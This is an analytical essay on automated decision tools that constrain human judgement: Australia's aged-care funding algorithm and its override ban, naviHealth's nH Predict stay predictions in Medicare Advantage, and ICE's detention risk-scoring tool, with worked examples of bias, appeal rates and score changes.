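Formally, officials called assessment delegates still approve services and decide funding levels under the Aged Care Act 2024. But the Act requires them to follow the criteria in the Rules, and the department reads those criteria as allowing only the level of ongoing home support that the algorithm produces. A new edition of the assessors' manual, issued for 1 November 2025, limited overrides to short-term help, such as end-of-life care, and to residential care. In talking points for calls to the organisations that employ assessors, officials wrote that for ongoing home support the result "must be accepted by the assessor".

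The override button stayed in the software, and an assessor who presses it must give a reason. The department planned to monitor use of the button and raise any use outside the guidance with the assessor's organisation. The recorded reasons could have shown where clinicians thought the tool was failing, but assessors who have been told not to press the button will record few.

The released papers also contain prepared answers to awkward questions, including how anyone will know that the algorithm gives the correct result once assessors can no longer use clinical judgement. The answer given is that the algorithm is based on more than 22,000 assessments, that assessors use their judgement when they fill in the form, and that the department will keep reviewing the algorithm. All of this may be true, but none of it compares the algorithm's results with what people turned out to need.

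Another question is whether the calculation will allow for hardship or other extenuating circumstances. The answer describes the three layers and concludes that people with similar characteristics and needs will get the same funding, but it never mentions hardship. This is a fit-to-model justification written in advance, since it answers a question about people in unusual circumstances by describing how the model calculates everyone's funding.

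Assessors told the trade press that the tool "handcuffs" their professional judgement, according to Aged Care Insite's *Integrated Assessment Tool*. Lynda Henderson, one of the tool's designers, said she felt "fury" that the government had turned it into a prescriptive algorithm.

### Requests for review

An older person who disagrees with a funding level has 28 days from receiving the notice to ask the department to reconsider. Many people don't know how their result was reached, which makes it hard for them to say what is wrong with it. Even so, around 800 people had asked for a review by about April 2026. The Older Persons Advocacy Network, which helps people with such complaints, reported a 50 per cent rise in requests for information and advocacy.

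Around mid-2026, the Aged Care Guide published a breakdown of 541 review requests. Reviewers affirmed 92 decisions and changed or set aside 132, about 59 per cent of those they ruled on. Applicants withdrew another 215 requests, and the remaining 102 had no legal standing.

That percentage is not the tool's error rate, because people with surprising results had the most reason to ask for a review. It also doesn't separate cases where an assessor entered a wrong answer from cases where the algorithm handled correct answers badly. The aged care minister, Sam Rae, said in March 2026 that complaints were minimal. But complaints are also a poor measure, because a frail person who cannot see how the algorithm reached its result may well accept it.

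The priority algorithm has drawn similar objections. *Aged care watchdog confirms Labor's failures hurting older Australians*, a press release from the Nationals, an opposition party, cites evidence given to the Senate that the algorithm rated only 129 of more than 100,000 people as urgent. A category for emergencies ought to be small, so the count alone doesn't prove that the threshold is too high. Settling that would require finding out what happened to the people just below it.

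One family complained to the Commonwealth Ombudsman about the case of their mother, who has a progressive neurological disease. SocialMag (2026) reports that she faced a wait of ten to eleven months despite her considerable needs. A progressive disease can get much worse in that time, so an assessment that was accurate on the day may be out of date when help arrives. A clinician could foresee this during the interview but had no power to move her up the queue. Her case shows how a disputed priority category can affect a family, but not how often this happens.

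### The Ombudsman's report

The Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, began investigating in April 2026. HelloCare's *Ombudsman investigating complaints about aged care tool* (2026) reports that he was at first looking at complaints about the system and not at the algorithm, a distinction critics thought bordered on the absurd. In *Ombudsman probe must go further on Aged Care algorithm* (2026), MND Australia, a charity for people with motor neurone disease, asked him to go further.

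Anderson's 104-page report, published on 26 October 2026, found that the way the department had set up and run the system was unreasonable. He also judged many of the results inappropriate (Orange City Life, *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions*), but his investigation did not test the algorithm's clinical accuracy or produce an error rate (EconoTimes, *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions*, 2026).

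Anderson found that assessors have no legal authority to replace the system's decisions, even those they judge clinically inappropriate. The department had cited "clear legal guidance" when it justified the override ban to assessors, but Anderson wrote that it "did not, and may still not, understand" key parts of the legal framework it had created.

Public information did not adequately explain how an assessor's answers produce a result, and Anderson called the tool a "technological black box". A year earlier, in an internal email on 19 October 2025, an official had written that independent experts could examine the algorithm because it was "not a black box model". The two descriptions are compatible because outsiders could easily inspect the equations if they had them, but the department had not published them.

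Anderson found that the department had not followed two of the Robodebt inquiry's recommendations. One was on explaining automated decisions and opening them to scrutiny, and the other called for an oversight body to audit them. On 6 October 2026, less than three weeks before his report, the department published information about the funding algorithm. He welcomed this but said it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use it to reproduce people's results.

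The department pointed to the 22,000 trial assessments and to more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25, which it had used to adjust the algorithm. Anderson replied that the trials and consultations concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. According to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*, which relays a report in The Guardian, he found that government information gave the impression that the trials and consultations concerned the current model, and he found no meaningful consultation on that model. The Aged Care Guide also reports evidence from a Senate hearing that nobody had trialled the algorithm before the rollout or consulted providers and consumer advocates before removing the override.

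Private and public organisations carry out the assessments under five-year contracts worth A$1.5 billion (Australian National Audit Office, *Aged care single assessment system*). Anderson found that the department had not enforced the contracts' quality-control requirements or checked whether all assessors held the required clinical qualifications. The department also made too little use of complaints to detect faults.

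The most important of the report's ten recommendations would change the law to let assessment delegates substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. Anderson also wanted clearer explanations of how to seek a review, stronger audits, and a thorough review of the assessment laws and the rules behind the algorithm. He thought the weaknesses he had found justified an independent clinical evaluation to provide the evidence missing from his investigation.

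The department merely "noted" the recommendation on overrides and pointed to a narrower process for escalating complex cases.

### The argument from consistency

The government has a reasonable case for standardising assessments. The old arrangements produced inconsistent results, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *About aged care assessments*. Aged care funding is limited, and the department argues that a standard calculation shares it consistently and equitably. If every assessor could raise a level at will, people with a generous assessor would get more than equally frail people with a strict one, and less money would be left for people still waiting. Grove and colleagues' comparison of formulas with experts, described earlier, also gives some reason to distrust individual judgement.

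But a tool can treat everyone alike and make the same mistake about each of them. Suppose, as an invented example, that a woman needs level 5. Five assessors working without the tool would place her at five different levels, while the tool always gives her the same one. Statisticians divide the errors in such a case into two parts:

Average squared error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average result lies from the right one, and variance is how widely the results scatter around their own average.

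| | Levels given | Bias | Variance | Average squared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Five assessors | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Tool, one level too low | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Tool, two levels too low | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | −2 | 0 | 4 |

On this measure, a tool that is always one level too low does better than these assessors, but one that is always two levels too low does worse. Consistency reduces the variance to zero without changing the bias, so a biased tool can still be better than the assessors if its bias is small enough. No one has published a measurement of that bias. The Hindustan Times article raises the possibility that the algorithm sets funding systematically lower than experts would and underestimates cognitive, safety and complex care needs. If so, the same kinds of people will lose out every time, with no chance of getting an assessor who notices.

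The tool is also less consistent than it looks, because an assessor still decides how to record an answer and which scales to use. Two assessors who describe the same person differently can get different levels from the same algorithm, and their disagreement is harder to see because it is in the recorded answers rather than the final decision. "Similar needs" means only similar entries on the form, so two people whose entries match will get the same level even if one has a problem that the form doesn't record.

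Grove and colleagues' finding doesn't justify the ban on overrides either, because there is no public evidence that anyone has validated this algorithm. The department could limit overrides without banning them by requiring a written reason and a second clinician's agreement, then checking whether the people whose levels changed needed the extra care. That would cost money and bring back some inconsistency, but it would produce evidence about the tool's bias.

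### A clinician who cannot disagree

An older person meets a trained professional, who asks about their health and daily life, and later receives a formal decision from an assessment delegate. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Assessor Portal User Guide 10* (2026) states that clinical delegates can "approve" a person for every classification level. For ongoing home support, this means agreeing to the level the algorithm has produced.

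Few people who receive a home-care level this way would guess that the clinician who assessed them at home could not change it. They would assume that the clinician would have raised the level if it were plainly too low, and so take the clinician's silence as independent agreement with the result. Senator Anne Ruston, the opposition's health spokeswoman, said the government could not claim that a qualified human was in control of a result the assessor could not override.

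The department also relied on the assessors' professional standing to defend the tool. In its prepared answers, it credited their clinical judgement for good assessments, but when the press reported bad results, it blamed the assessors, according to The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong*. Monique Ryan, an independent member of parliament, said this missed the point. Some errors surely begin with a badly completed form, which no algorithm can repair. But assessors also took some of the blame when they had completed the form correctly and the tool still gave an absurd level, which they had no power to change.

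In *What if the computer is wrong*, an earlier Commonwealth Ombudsman report on an immigration case, Anderson told agencies to accept that an automated output could be wrong and to check it when there was a serious question about it. In home care, the assessor is best placed to raise such a question, having met the applicant and seen the result.

### Attempts to restore the override

Peter Willcocks, a member of the government's aged care advisory panel, has compared the tool to Robodebt. But Robodebt's averaging broke the law, whereas the department reads the aged care rules as requiring delegates to follow the algorithm. Restoring the override therefore probably needs new legislation.

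In 2026, Ruston introduced a private member's bill, the Aged Care Amendment (Restoring Human Override for Aged Care Needs Assessments) Bill. It would let assessors change a result if, in their clinical judgement, the tool is wrong. Notices would have to explain how the tool was used, and anyone assessed since November 2025 could seek a new assessment (HelloCare, 2026). Twenty-one federal politicians from different parties signed an open letter calling for human oversight. A Change.org petition, *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide*, claims that the Senate has passed such a bill and that the government is blocking it in the House of Representatives.

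In late November 2026, a Senate committee renewed the call for an immediate change in the law to let clinicians override the algorithms. This was one of 19 recommendations in its interim report, according to Cedar News' *Report finds Support at Home co-payments should be reviewed* (26 November 2026). Senators argued that the two algorithms often underestimate need. HeadTopics' *Senate Recommends Review of Aged Care Co-Payments and Algorithm Oversight* reported that the committee was also concerned about a new mechanism for people with complex needs, which critics considered too inflexible at the point of assessment. Rae defended the government's wider record by pointing out that it had doubled the aged care budget to A$44 billion, and he attributed unspent funds to providers' limited capacity. Limited capacity may help explain the queue, but it doesn't address the complaint that the algorithm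 puts people at the wrong level.

In a joint statement, Rae and the health minister, Mark Butler, conceded that the assessment system "isn't always getting it right". So far the government has preferred reviews to overrides. In July 2026 it announced a procedure for assessors to refer wrong decisions to the department, but Anderson doubted that this would be enough. On 16 October it announced a stronger form of review for some decisions, and it expects a route for exceptional circumstances to open in January 2027.

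Under the review process, the algorithm's level stands until somebody asks for a change and the department agrees. An override would let the assessor correct the level before the older person received it. Treating review as an exception also assumes that errors are rare, which nobody has established. The government has commissioned an independent review of the funding and priority algorithms and plans to publish the findings in the first half of 2027.

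## Predicted lengths of stay in US health insurance

naviHealth, an American company, manages patients' care after hospital on behalf of insurers. Its algorithm, nH Predict, estimates how long a patient will need to stay in a nursing facility. Staff could approve a longer stay, whereas Australian assessors have no legal power to change the funding level that the home-care algorithm sets. However, former naviHealth employees told reporters that they risked dismissal if stays ran longer than predicted. UnitedHealth Group, which owns the insurer UnitedHealthcare, acquired naviHealth in 2020 and is now defending a lawsuit over the tool.

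The patients belong to Medicare Advantage. Medicare is the federal health insurance programme for Americans aged 65 and over, and Medicare Advantage lets them receive it through a private insurer. The government pays the insurer a set amount for each member, so the insurer makes more money when members use less care. Insurers can save a lot on care after a hospital stay. *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, puts the average cost to traditional Medicare of a stay in a skilled nursing facility at about $14,650 in 2022. Thirty days of nursing and therapy visits at home cost about $1,907.

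### From similar patients to one patient's last day

nH Predict uses a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function to find similar people in a database of six million past patients. It then predicts the patient's medical needs, length of stay and discharge date, according to Association of Health Care Journalists' *STAT's 'Denied by AI' series a model of solid investigative journalism* (2024), which summarises an investigation by the news outlet STAT. This is useful for planning. A family that expects someone home in about two weeks can arrange a carer or order a handrail.

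An average can be correct for a group of similar patients without showing when any one of them will be ready to leave. Suppose ten similar patients needed 8, 10, 11, 12, 14, 16, 18, 21, 26 and 30 days, an average of 16.6. If the next ten patients need the same lengths of stay and the insurer stops paying after day 17, four of them will lose coverage before they are ready to leave, one of them 13 days early.

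Length of stay is also a proxy for how much care patients needed. Past patients may have gone home because they were well enough, or because they could no longer afford to stay. Medicare's own rules cover a stay based on the individual patient's needs. Among other conditions, the patient must need skilled nursing or rehabilitation every day and in practice be able to get it only as an inpatient in a skilled nursing facility.

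According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), a care coordinator, such as a nurse or physical therapist, uses the prediction to help choose the date of a patient's next review. On that date, the coordinator collects records from the facility, then either approves more days or refers the case to a medical director, a physician who can end coverage. The patient receives a notice that coverage is ending, but gets a detailed explanation only after appealing.

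So the prediction can influence when a patient's cover comes into question even if it plays no part in the physician's decision. In at least one case, it was also among the reasons given for ending cover. A patient named Walter entered a nursing facility in June 2019 with a predicted stay of 16.6 days. STAT's reporters Ross and Herman found that a naviHealth medical director cited this figure in asserting that she had recovered enough that she no longer met Medicare's criteria. The denial came two days later, on her 17th day in the facility, according to the lawyer's account in the Senate report.

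This was a fit-to-model justification. The prediction described patients like Walter and could not show that she herself had recovered. Her case does not show how UnitedHealthcare treated its own members, because her insurer was a different company, Security Health Plan, and UnitedHealth did not yet own naviHealth.

### A target of one per cent

In November 2023, STAT reported that naviHealth's target for that year was to keep patients' stays within 1 per cent of the days the algorithm predicted. Former employees said that missing the target could lead to discipline or dismissal, even when Medicare's rules justified the extra days. *Denied by AI*, the Online Journalism Awards entry for STAT's series, describes this as an overall target and adds that whistleblowers complained that technology was usurping their medical judgement.

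One per cent of 16.6 days is about four hours. No forecast of recovery from a stroke or a broken hip could be that precise for each patient. A target across all patients is easier to meet, because long stays can offset short ones. If the predictions were right on average, staff might meet it without shortening anyone's stay. The target matters most when patients need more time than the algorithm predicts, which is when staff most need to be free to depart from the prediction.

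In another invented example, a coordinator has 100 patients, each with a predicted stay of 16.6 days, or 1,660 days in total. They turn out to need 20 days each on average, or 2,000 in total. A target of staying within 1 per cent of the prediction allows no more than about 1,677 days, so the coordinator has to cut about 323 days.

| | Average days per patient |
| --- | --- |
| Algorithm's prediction | 16.6 |
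| What patients needed | 20.0 |
| What the records show after the cuts | 16.8 |

The algorithm now looks almost perfect. A better algorithm that had predicted 20 days would appear to be off by more than three days. Because staff shortened stays to match the predictions, comparing the two can no longer show whether the predictions were good. If the company later added these records to its database, the next version of the algorithm would also learn to predict about 16.8 days for such patients.

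A useful check of the predictions would need evidence unaffected by the target, such as how patients fared after discharge, or how long they stayed when nobody was trying to meet a prediction. Dropping the target would be the obvious first step.

Doctors and therapists in the nursing facilities were best placed to notice the problem because they saw the patients every day. KFF Health News quotes a critic of the insurers who said that, in all the cases she and her colleagues saw, the patient's own clinicians disagreed with the denial. These were disputed cases, so they don't show how often clinicians disagreed overall. But the clinicians couldn't extend the cover, and naviHealth's coordinators, who could, had a target to meet.

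### Denial rates from 2019 to 2022

The Senate subcommittee obtained figures on how often UnitedHealthcare initially refused prior authorisation requests for three kinds of care after a hospital stay. In prior authorisation, an insurer decides whether to pay for care before the patient receives it.

| Year | All three | Skilled nursing facilities | Inpatient rehabilitation facilities | Long-term acute care hospitals |
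| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | 8.7% | 1.4% | 43.6% | 53.7% |
| 2020 | 10.9% | 4.1% | 41.8% | 50.9% |
| 2021 | 16.3% | 7.3% | 55.4% | 69.2% |
| 2022 | 22.7% | 12.6% | 71.4% | 83.7% |

The insurer's denial rate for all types of care hardly changed over the same period, rising from 7.3 to 7.6 per cent, so an outsider who saw only that rate would have missed the increase for skilled nursing facilities. The denial rate for those facilities was nine times higher in 2022, which the subcommittee calls the first full year in which naviHealth managed these requests for UnitedHealthcare. UnitedHealth says naviHealth had been providing some of the services since July 2019.

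These figures are limited evidence about nH Predict because they count refusals to admit patients, whereas the main complaint about the tool is that it cut short the stays of patients already admitted. UnitedHealth also says that naviHealth doesn't use nH Predict for inpatient rehabilitation or long-term acute care hospitals. Multiplying the requests by the denial rates gives about 52,000 more refusals in 2022 than in 2019, and those two kinds of facility account for about 21,000 of them. If the company is right, nH Predict didn't cause that part of the increase.

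The other insurers did not follow the same pattern. Humana had contracted with naviHealth since 2017, but its denial rate for skilled nursing facility requests fell from 7.1 per cent in 2019 to 6.3 per cent in 2022. CVS, which owns the insurer Aetna, denied 19.7 per cent of these requests in 2022, a rate well above UnitedHealthcare's.

A higher denial rate doesn't show that more of the denials were wrong, either. In 2021, UnitedHealthcare tested a different tool, for approving requests automatically, and found that cases moved faster and more of them ended in denial. According to the minutes of an internal committee, the extra denials were due to evidence against the requests that reviewers had originally missed. That may be true, but the insurer also saved money on each extra denial. Independent doctors would have to read the files to determine whether those denials were justified.

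The subcommittee found a presentation from January 2022 that included a diagram of a typical patient's path. According to the notes beneath it, a coordinator "completes nH Predict to determine optimal" placement while the patient is still in hospital. UnitedHealth told the subcommittee that the document was wrong if it suggested that the algorithm decided admissions. In its 2026 court filing, the company says that coordinators have not used the tool for any part of prior authorisation since May 2023, which suggests that they used it for some part before then.

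### The claim of a 90 per cent error rate

The lawsuit claims that nH Predict has an error rate of 90 per cent. That figure is based on denials reversed on appeal, so it covers only people who appealed. The lawsuit also claims that just 0.2 per cent of policyholders appeal, according to The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors. The Senate report found that patients across Medicare Advantage appealed fewer than 10 per cent of refused prior authorisation requests in 2022.

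Suppose an insurer issues 10,000 denials. Patients appeal 1,000 of them and win 900, a reversal rate of 90 per cent. Assume for now that every reversal corrects a mistake. The overall error rate still depends almost entirely on the other 9,000 denials, which nobody has checked.

| Share of the 9,000 unappealed denials that were wrong | Wrong denials in total | Error rate for all 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
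| 0% | 900 | 9% |
| 5% | 1,350 | 13.5% |
| 50% | 5,400 | 54% |
| 90% | 9,000 | 90% |

Each row has the same reversal rate, 90 per cent. That rate applies to all denials only if the people who accepted a denial had cases as strong as those of the people who appealed. If 0.2 per cent of the 10,000 denials were appealed, there would be only 20 appeals and 18 reversals, which would show that at least 0.18 per cent of the denials were wrong and almost nothing more.

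As with Australia's home-care reviews, people with strong cases have more reason to appeal, but some frail patients will accept a denial that is plainly wrong.

An insurer may also reverse a denial that it still thinks was right. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care*, an analysis by the health policy research organisation KFF, explains that an independent reviewer considers any appeal the insurer rejects. If the reviewer sides with the patient, the insurer's public quality rating suffers. An insurer that expects few appeals may therefore prefer to concede them.

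UnitedHealthcare's plans could make appeals even less representative. In December 2022 a group of employees met to discuss using machine learning to identify cases likely to end in an appeal, so that the company could act on them earlier. One stated aim was to make the correct decision the first time. But if a company takes special care with patients who are likely to appeal, it will have fewer reversals even if it treats other patients no better.

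The 90 per cent figure also can't measure the accuracy of nH Predict's forecasts, because it is based on reversals of decisions about whether patients should have had cover.

A better method is to take a sample of denials, whether or not anyone appealed, and have experts review them. The health department's Inspector General did this for denials that Medicare Advantage insurers issued in 2019 and found that 13 per cent of the refused prior authorisation requests met Medicare's rules. Applied to the whole year, that rate would mean 84,812 wrongful refusals, so even a modest error rate can harm many people. Care after hospital was among the areas where reviewers most often found wrongful refusals. The sample covered many insurers and kinds of care and did not test nH Predict, so the 13 per cent figure, like the 90 per cent one, is not the tool's error rate.

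The Inspector General has since published further reports on refusals of care after a hospital stay, and KFF considers these reports consistent with the Senate's findings. In response, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley demanded records from the three insurers, according to Blumenthal's office (*Blumenthal & Hawley Press Medicare Advantage Insurers About Refusal of Care*).

### UnitedHealth's defence

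UnitedHealth says that nH Predict supports care and doesn't decide coverage. A naviHealth spokesman told KFF Health News that the predicted lengths of stay "are estimates only". In its court filing, the company says that coordinators set review dates by their own clinical judgement and can approve care, but only medical directors can deny it. It says these physicians apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on the tool.

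The company also has a fair argument for reviewing stays. Congress set up private Medicare plans partly to control costs, and a patient who no longer needs daily skilled care doesn't qualify for a skilled nursing facility. A shorter stay isn't always worse. The Senate report acknowledges studies in which Medicare Advantage members used less care after leaving the hospital but did at least as well as other Medicare patients. Most of that evidence dates from 2018 or earlier, before UnitedHealthcare began working with naviHealth.

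But requiring a physician to sign every denial doesn't answer the complaint about the target, because the target affects coordinators before a physician sees the case. A coordinator who is over target has a reason to stop approving extra days and refer the patient to a medical director. That physician may judge the case carefully, but a coordinator with no target might have approved the stay without a referral. The medical director would never see that a forecast had led to the referral.

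### Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group

Patients and the families of patients who had died sued UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota on 14 November 2023, the day STAT published its report on the target. They want to represent everyone whose benefits the company denied because of nH Predict.

In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because the federal Medicare Act overrides them. He let two continue, for breach of contract and breach of the implied duty to act in good faith. UnitedHealthcare promised in its policy documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make decisions about care, and the plaintiffs say the company used an algorithm instead. In June 2025 the judge refused to reconsider his ruling but confirmed that the contract claims cover only breaches of the policy documents.

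UnitedHealth then asked to limit the first stage of evidence-gathering to whether nH Predict had replaced physicians in the named plaintiffs' own cases, but the court refused. A magistrate judge's *Order* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, March 2026) set out what the company must hand over. The required material includes documents on the tool's purpose and whether its designers meant it to replace physicians, on how the company evaluated, paid and disciplined the staff who make recommendations about post-hospital care, and on the work of its internal AI Review Board. Some of these documents go back to 2017, so the plaintiffs can compare practices before and after the company adopted the tool.

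UnitedHealth doesn't have to produce the source code for nH Predict, or the data, rules and medical guidelines behind it. The magistrate judge accepted that these were irrelevant to a contract claim. She left the central question, whether nH Predict determines coverage, for a later stage of the case.

U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), issued in May, gave the plaintiffs until 14 September to submit expert evidence in support of a class action. The latest dispute concerns the plaintiffs' claim that members overpaid for their insurance because they were promised decisions by clinicians and did not get them. On 10 August UnitedHealth asked to add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which restricts lawsuits over prices that a company has filed with a regulator. In *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants'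 Motion* (2026), filed a week later, the plaintiffs argue that the company had known about this theory of damages for more than two years and asked too late.

Even a final judgment may not settle how often the denials were wrong, because the judge dismissed the claims that would have required him to decide whether patients were entitled to more care. The remaining claims concern whether the company kept its promise about who would make the decisions. The records on staff targets could matter a great deal here, particularly if they show that coordinators had little real freedom to approve a longer stay.

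### Medicare's rules on predictions

Since January 2024, federal rules have required Medicare Advantage insurers to follow traditional Medicare's criteria where those are fully established. An insurer can refuse care in a particular setting after a hospital stay only if the patient doesn't meet the criteria for that setting. In February 2024 the agency that runs Medicare added that insurers may use artificial intelligence to help predict a patient's length of stay, but must base decisions about medical need on "the individual patient's circumstances".

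Under these rules, insurers can't end a patient's cover solely because a model predicts that similar patients leave after 17 days. The Senate subcommittee objected that the agency hadn't explained how insurers should stop a prediction from influencing the person who assesses each patient's circumstances. A reviewer who knows the predicted date can find individual reasons for ending cover on that date, and each denial will then appear to comply with the rules.

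An auditor could learn more by comparing many files. If cover usually ended on or just after the predicted day, even for patients who recovered at very different rates, the prediction was probably influencing the decisions. Some clustering around that day would be legitimate because coordinators use the predictions to schedule reviews, so the auditor would also have to check how often those reviews extended cover.

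The subcommittee recommended that insurers disclose how they use predictive tools and that their internal committees adopt rules to keep the tools from influencing human reviewers. It also asked the Medicare agency to collect denial rates for each kind of care and audit insurers whose rates rise sharply. The agency had earlier declined to make insurers report which software contributed to a decision, because it thought the reports would not be worth the extra work. In August 2024 it proposed collecting more detailed figures on services.

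Traditional Medicare has rarely required prior authorisation, but in January 2026 it began a six-year trial of it in six states. Under the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction model, or WISeR, private companies use artificial intelligence to help review requests for selected services, and a clinician must make any decision to refuse. The companies receive a share of the savings from care that Medicare doesn't pay for, so they have a financial interest in refusals, much as Medicare Advantage insurers do.

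## The US immigration detention score

naviHealth reportedly pressed its staff to keep to its tool's predictions. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that detains and deports immigrants, went the other way. When its supervisors kept disagreeing with a tool that recommended whom to detain, ICE changed the tool.

ICE began testing its scoring tool, the Risk Classification Assessment, in July 2012 and had introduced it nationwide by the end of January 2013. The tool was meant to guide decisions about 350,000 to 450,000 people a year. Evans and Koulish sued the government to obtain the scoring rules, and much of what outsiders know about how the tool works comes from their paper *Manipulating Risk* (2020).

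The law requires ICE to detain some people, such as those with certain criminal convictions. ICE can detain others while their deportation cases continue, release them on bond (a deposit of at least $1,500 that they lose if they fail to appear), or release them without bond. Regulations require ICE to decide each case by whether the person is dangerous or likely to flee. The Supreme Court has accepted this kind of detention, which is not a punishment for a crime, because it protects the public and prevents flight. A score that measured danger and flight risk would therefore give ICE a lawful reason for detaining someone.

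### Two scores and a grid

An ICE officer first records any "special vulnerability", such as pregnancy or serious illness, and the software checks whether the law requires detention. The software then calculates two scores.

The public-safety score is based mostly on criminal history. In the first version, the charge or conviction that had brought the person to ICE's attention added 2 points if its severity was low, 4 if moderate, 6 if high and 7 if highest. Other convictions, open warrants and suspected gang membership added further points. A charge of drink-driving or domestic violence added 7 points even without a conviction, although ICE classed both as low-severity offences.

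The flight-risk score adds points for warning signs, such as 5 for a final deportation order that the person has not appealed. It subtracts points for ties to the community, such as living with family, so a lower score indicates a lower flight risk.

The software sorts each score into low, medium or high. ICE changed the thresholds when it revised the rules in January 2014 and again in February 2015.

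| Risk level | 2012 rules | 2014 rules | 2015 rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public safety: low | 0 to 4 | 0 to 3 | 0 to 3 |
| Public safety: medium | 5 to 11 | 4 to 8 | 4 to 8 |
| Public safety: high | 12 or more | 9 or more | 9 or more |
| Flight: low | −5 or less | −2 or less | 1 or less |
| Flight: medium | −4 to 1 | −1 to 2 | 2 to 8 |
| Flight: high | 2 or more | 3 or more | 9 or more |

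A grid then gives a recommendation for each pair of levels. The version below applies to people whom the law does not require ICE to detain and who have no special vulnerability. "Bond" means detention with the option of paying for release, and "detain" means detention without that option.

| Flight risk | Public-safety risk | 2012 rules | 2014 rules | 2015 rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
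| Low | Low | Release | Release | Release |
| Low | Medium | Supervisor decides | Supervisor decides | Supervisor decides |
| Low | High | Bond | Bond | Detain |
| Medium | Low | Supervisor decides | Release | Supervisor decides |
| Medium | Medium | Supervisor decides | Supervisor decides | Detain |
| Medium | High | Bond | Detain | Detain |
| High | Low | Bond | Supervisor decides | Supervisor decides |
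| High | Medium | Bond | Bond | Detain |
| High | High | Bond | Detain | Detain |

A supervisor makes the final decision in every case and must give a reason for overriding a recommendation. "Supervisor decides" is not a recommendation, so a supervisor who then detains the person is not overriding one and does not have to give a reason.

### One person under three sets of rules

This example uses an invented person who has no criminal record and entered the United States without authorisation after 1 January 2014. They live with close family, have spent six months at one address and have a child who is a US citizen. Their public-safety score is 0, which is low under all three sets of rules. If no other factor applies, Evans and Koulish's tables give the following flight-risk scores.

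| | 2012 rules | 2014 rules | 2015 rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lives with immediate family | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Six months or more at one address | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| US citizen child | −2 | −3 | −1 |
| Unauthorised entry after 1 January 2014 | Not scored | Not scored | 14 |
| **Flight-risk score** | **−4** | **−9** | **11** |
| Flight-risk level | Medium | Low | High |
| Recommendation | Supervisor decides | Release | Supervisor decides |

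The 2012 column is hypothetical because ICE retired those rules in January 2014, before this person could have lived at a US address for six months.

The invented person is the same in every column, but their flight risk goes from medium to low to high. Under the 2015 rules, the date of entry far outweighs everything else. Evans and Koulish count at most six points of deductions for community ties, so a recent entrant with all six would still score 8, a medium risk. If the person had entered in December 2013 instead, they would have scored −3 and the tool would have recommended release.

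### Fewer overrides

In February 2013, soon after the national rollout, supervisors overrode a quarter of the tool's recommendations. The tool recommended detention without bond for 47 per cent of people, but supervisors imposed it on 76 per cent. It recommended release for 0.8 per cent and left the decision on another 20 per cent to supervisors, who released 10 per cent of people overall. These figures include people whom the law required ICE to detain.

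The most common reason for an override was expedited removal, a fast form of deportation without a court hearing. The law requires detention in these cases, but the tool recommended bond. The supervisors had found a real mistake, and ICE was right to correct it.

The second most common reason for overriding the tool was drink-driving. In about 30 per cent of cases with a drink-driving charge or conviction, supervisors refused the bond that the tool recommended. Some field offices detained everyone with a drink-driving record, while others set a standard bond of $25,000. The offices disagreed about policy, and the overrides could not show which of them were right about the risk. ICE's planners nevertheless proposed to check that the scores followed agency policy and to change them if necessary.

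In January 2014, ICE headquarters told field offices that it had changed the scoring to bring it closer to agency priorities and to "the actual Detain/Release decisions" that supervisors were making. It expected fewer overrides as a result.

For example, under the 2012 rules, one recent conviction for drug possession scored 2 points, which counted as a low public-safety risk. ICE then reclassified most drug possession as moderate, which scored 4 points, and lowered the top of the low band from 4 to 3, so the same conviction now made someone a medium risk. If their flight risk was low, the recommendation changed from release to "supervisor decides". In 2013, a supervisor who wanted to detain this person had to override the tool and explain why, but by February 2014 a supervisor could detain them without doing either.

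Some of the changes were more lenient. ICE lowered the severity of petty theft and illegal re-entry and gave family and housing more weight, which is why the invented person does best under the 2014 rules. But Evans and Koulish found that supervisors' decisions had led ICE to treat criminal records more harshly. The documents contained no evidence that people previously rated low-risk had committed crimes after release.

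### Scoring by enforcement priority

In November 2014 the Obama administration announced new priorities for deportation, and in February 2015 ICE rewrote the tool to match them. An internal guide listed each priority beside the recommendation the new scores would usually produce. It paired suspected gang members with detention without bond, for example, and people outside the priority groups with release.

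A government can reasonably decide to deport recent arrivals first, but the tool now reported that priority as flight risk, even though it doesn't show that a recent arrival will run away. The date of entry could in principle help predict who will flee, because recent arrivals might have weaker ties, but a fixed cut-off date is a poor way to use it. In early 2017, someone who had entered in January 2014 had been in the country for three years and still received 14 points. The new rules also ignored whether a person had absconded before, which is much more direct evidence of flight risk.

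The tool's own rules also suggest that some of its public-safety points did not measure danger. When it recommended detention, it also recommended a security level, which it calculated without the special points for drink-driving and domestic violence. A drink-driving charge therefore counted as much as intentional homicide when the tool assessed whether to detain someone, but only as a low or moderate offence when it assessed their security level. From 2015, suspected gang membership alone was enough to rate a person a high public-safety risk. An ICE training manual, written when suspected membership carried fewer points, applied all of them to a man who had been close to a gang in his teens but had since distanced himself.

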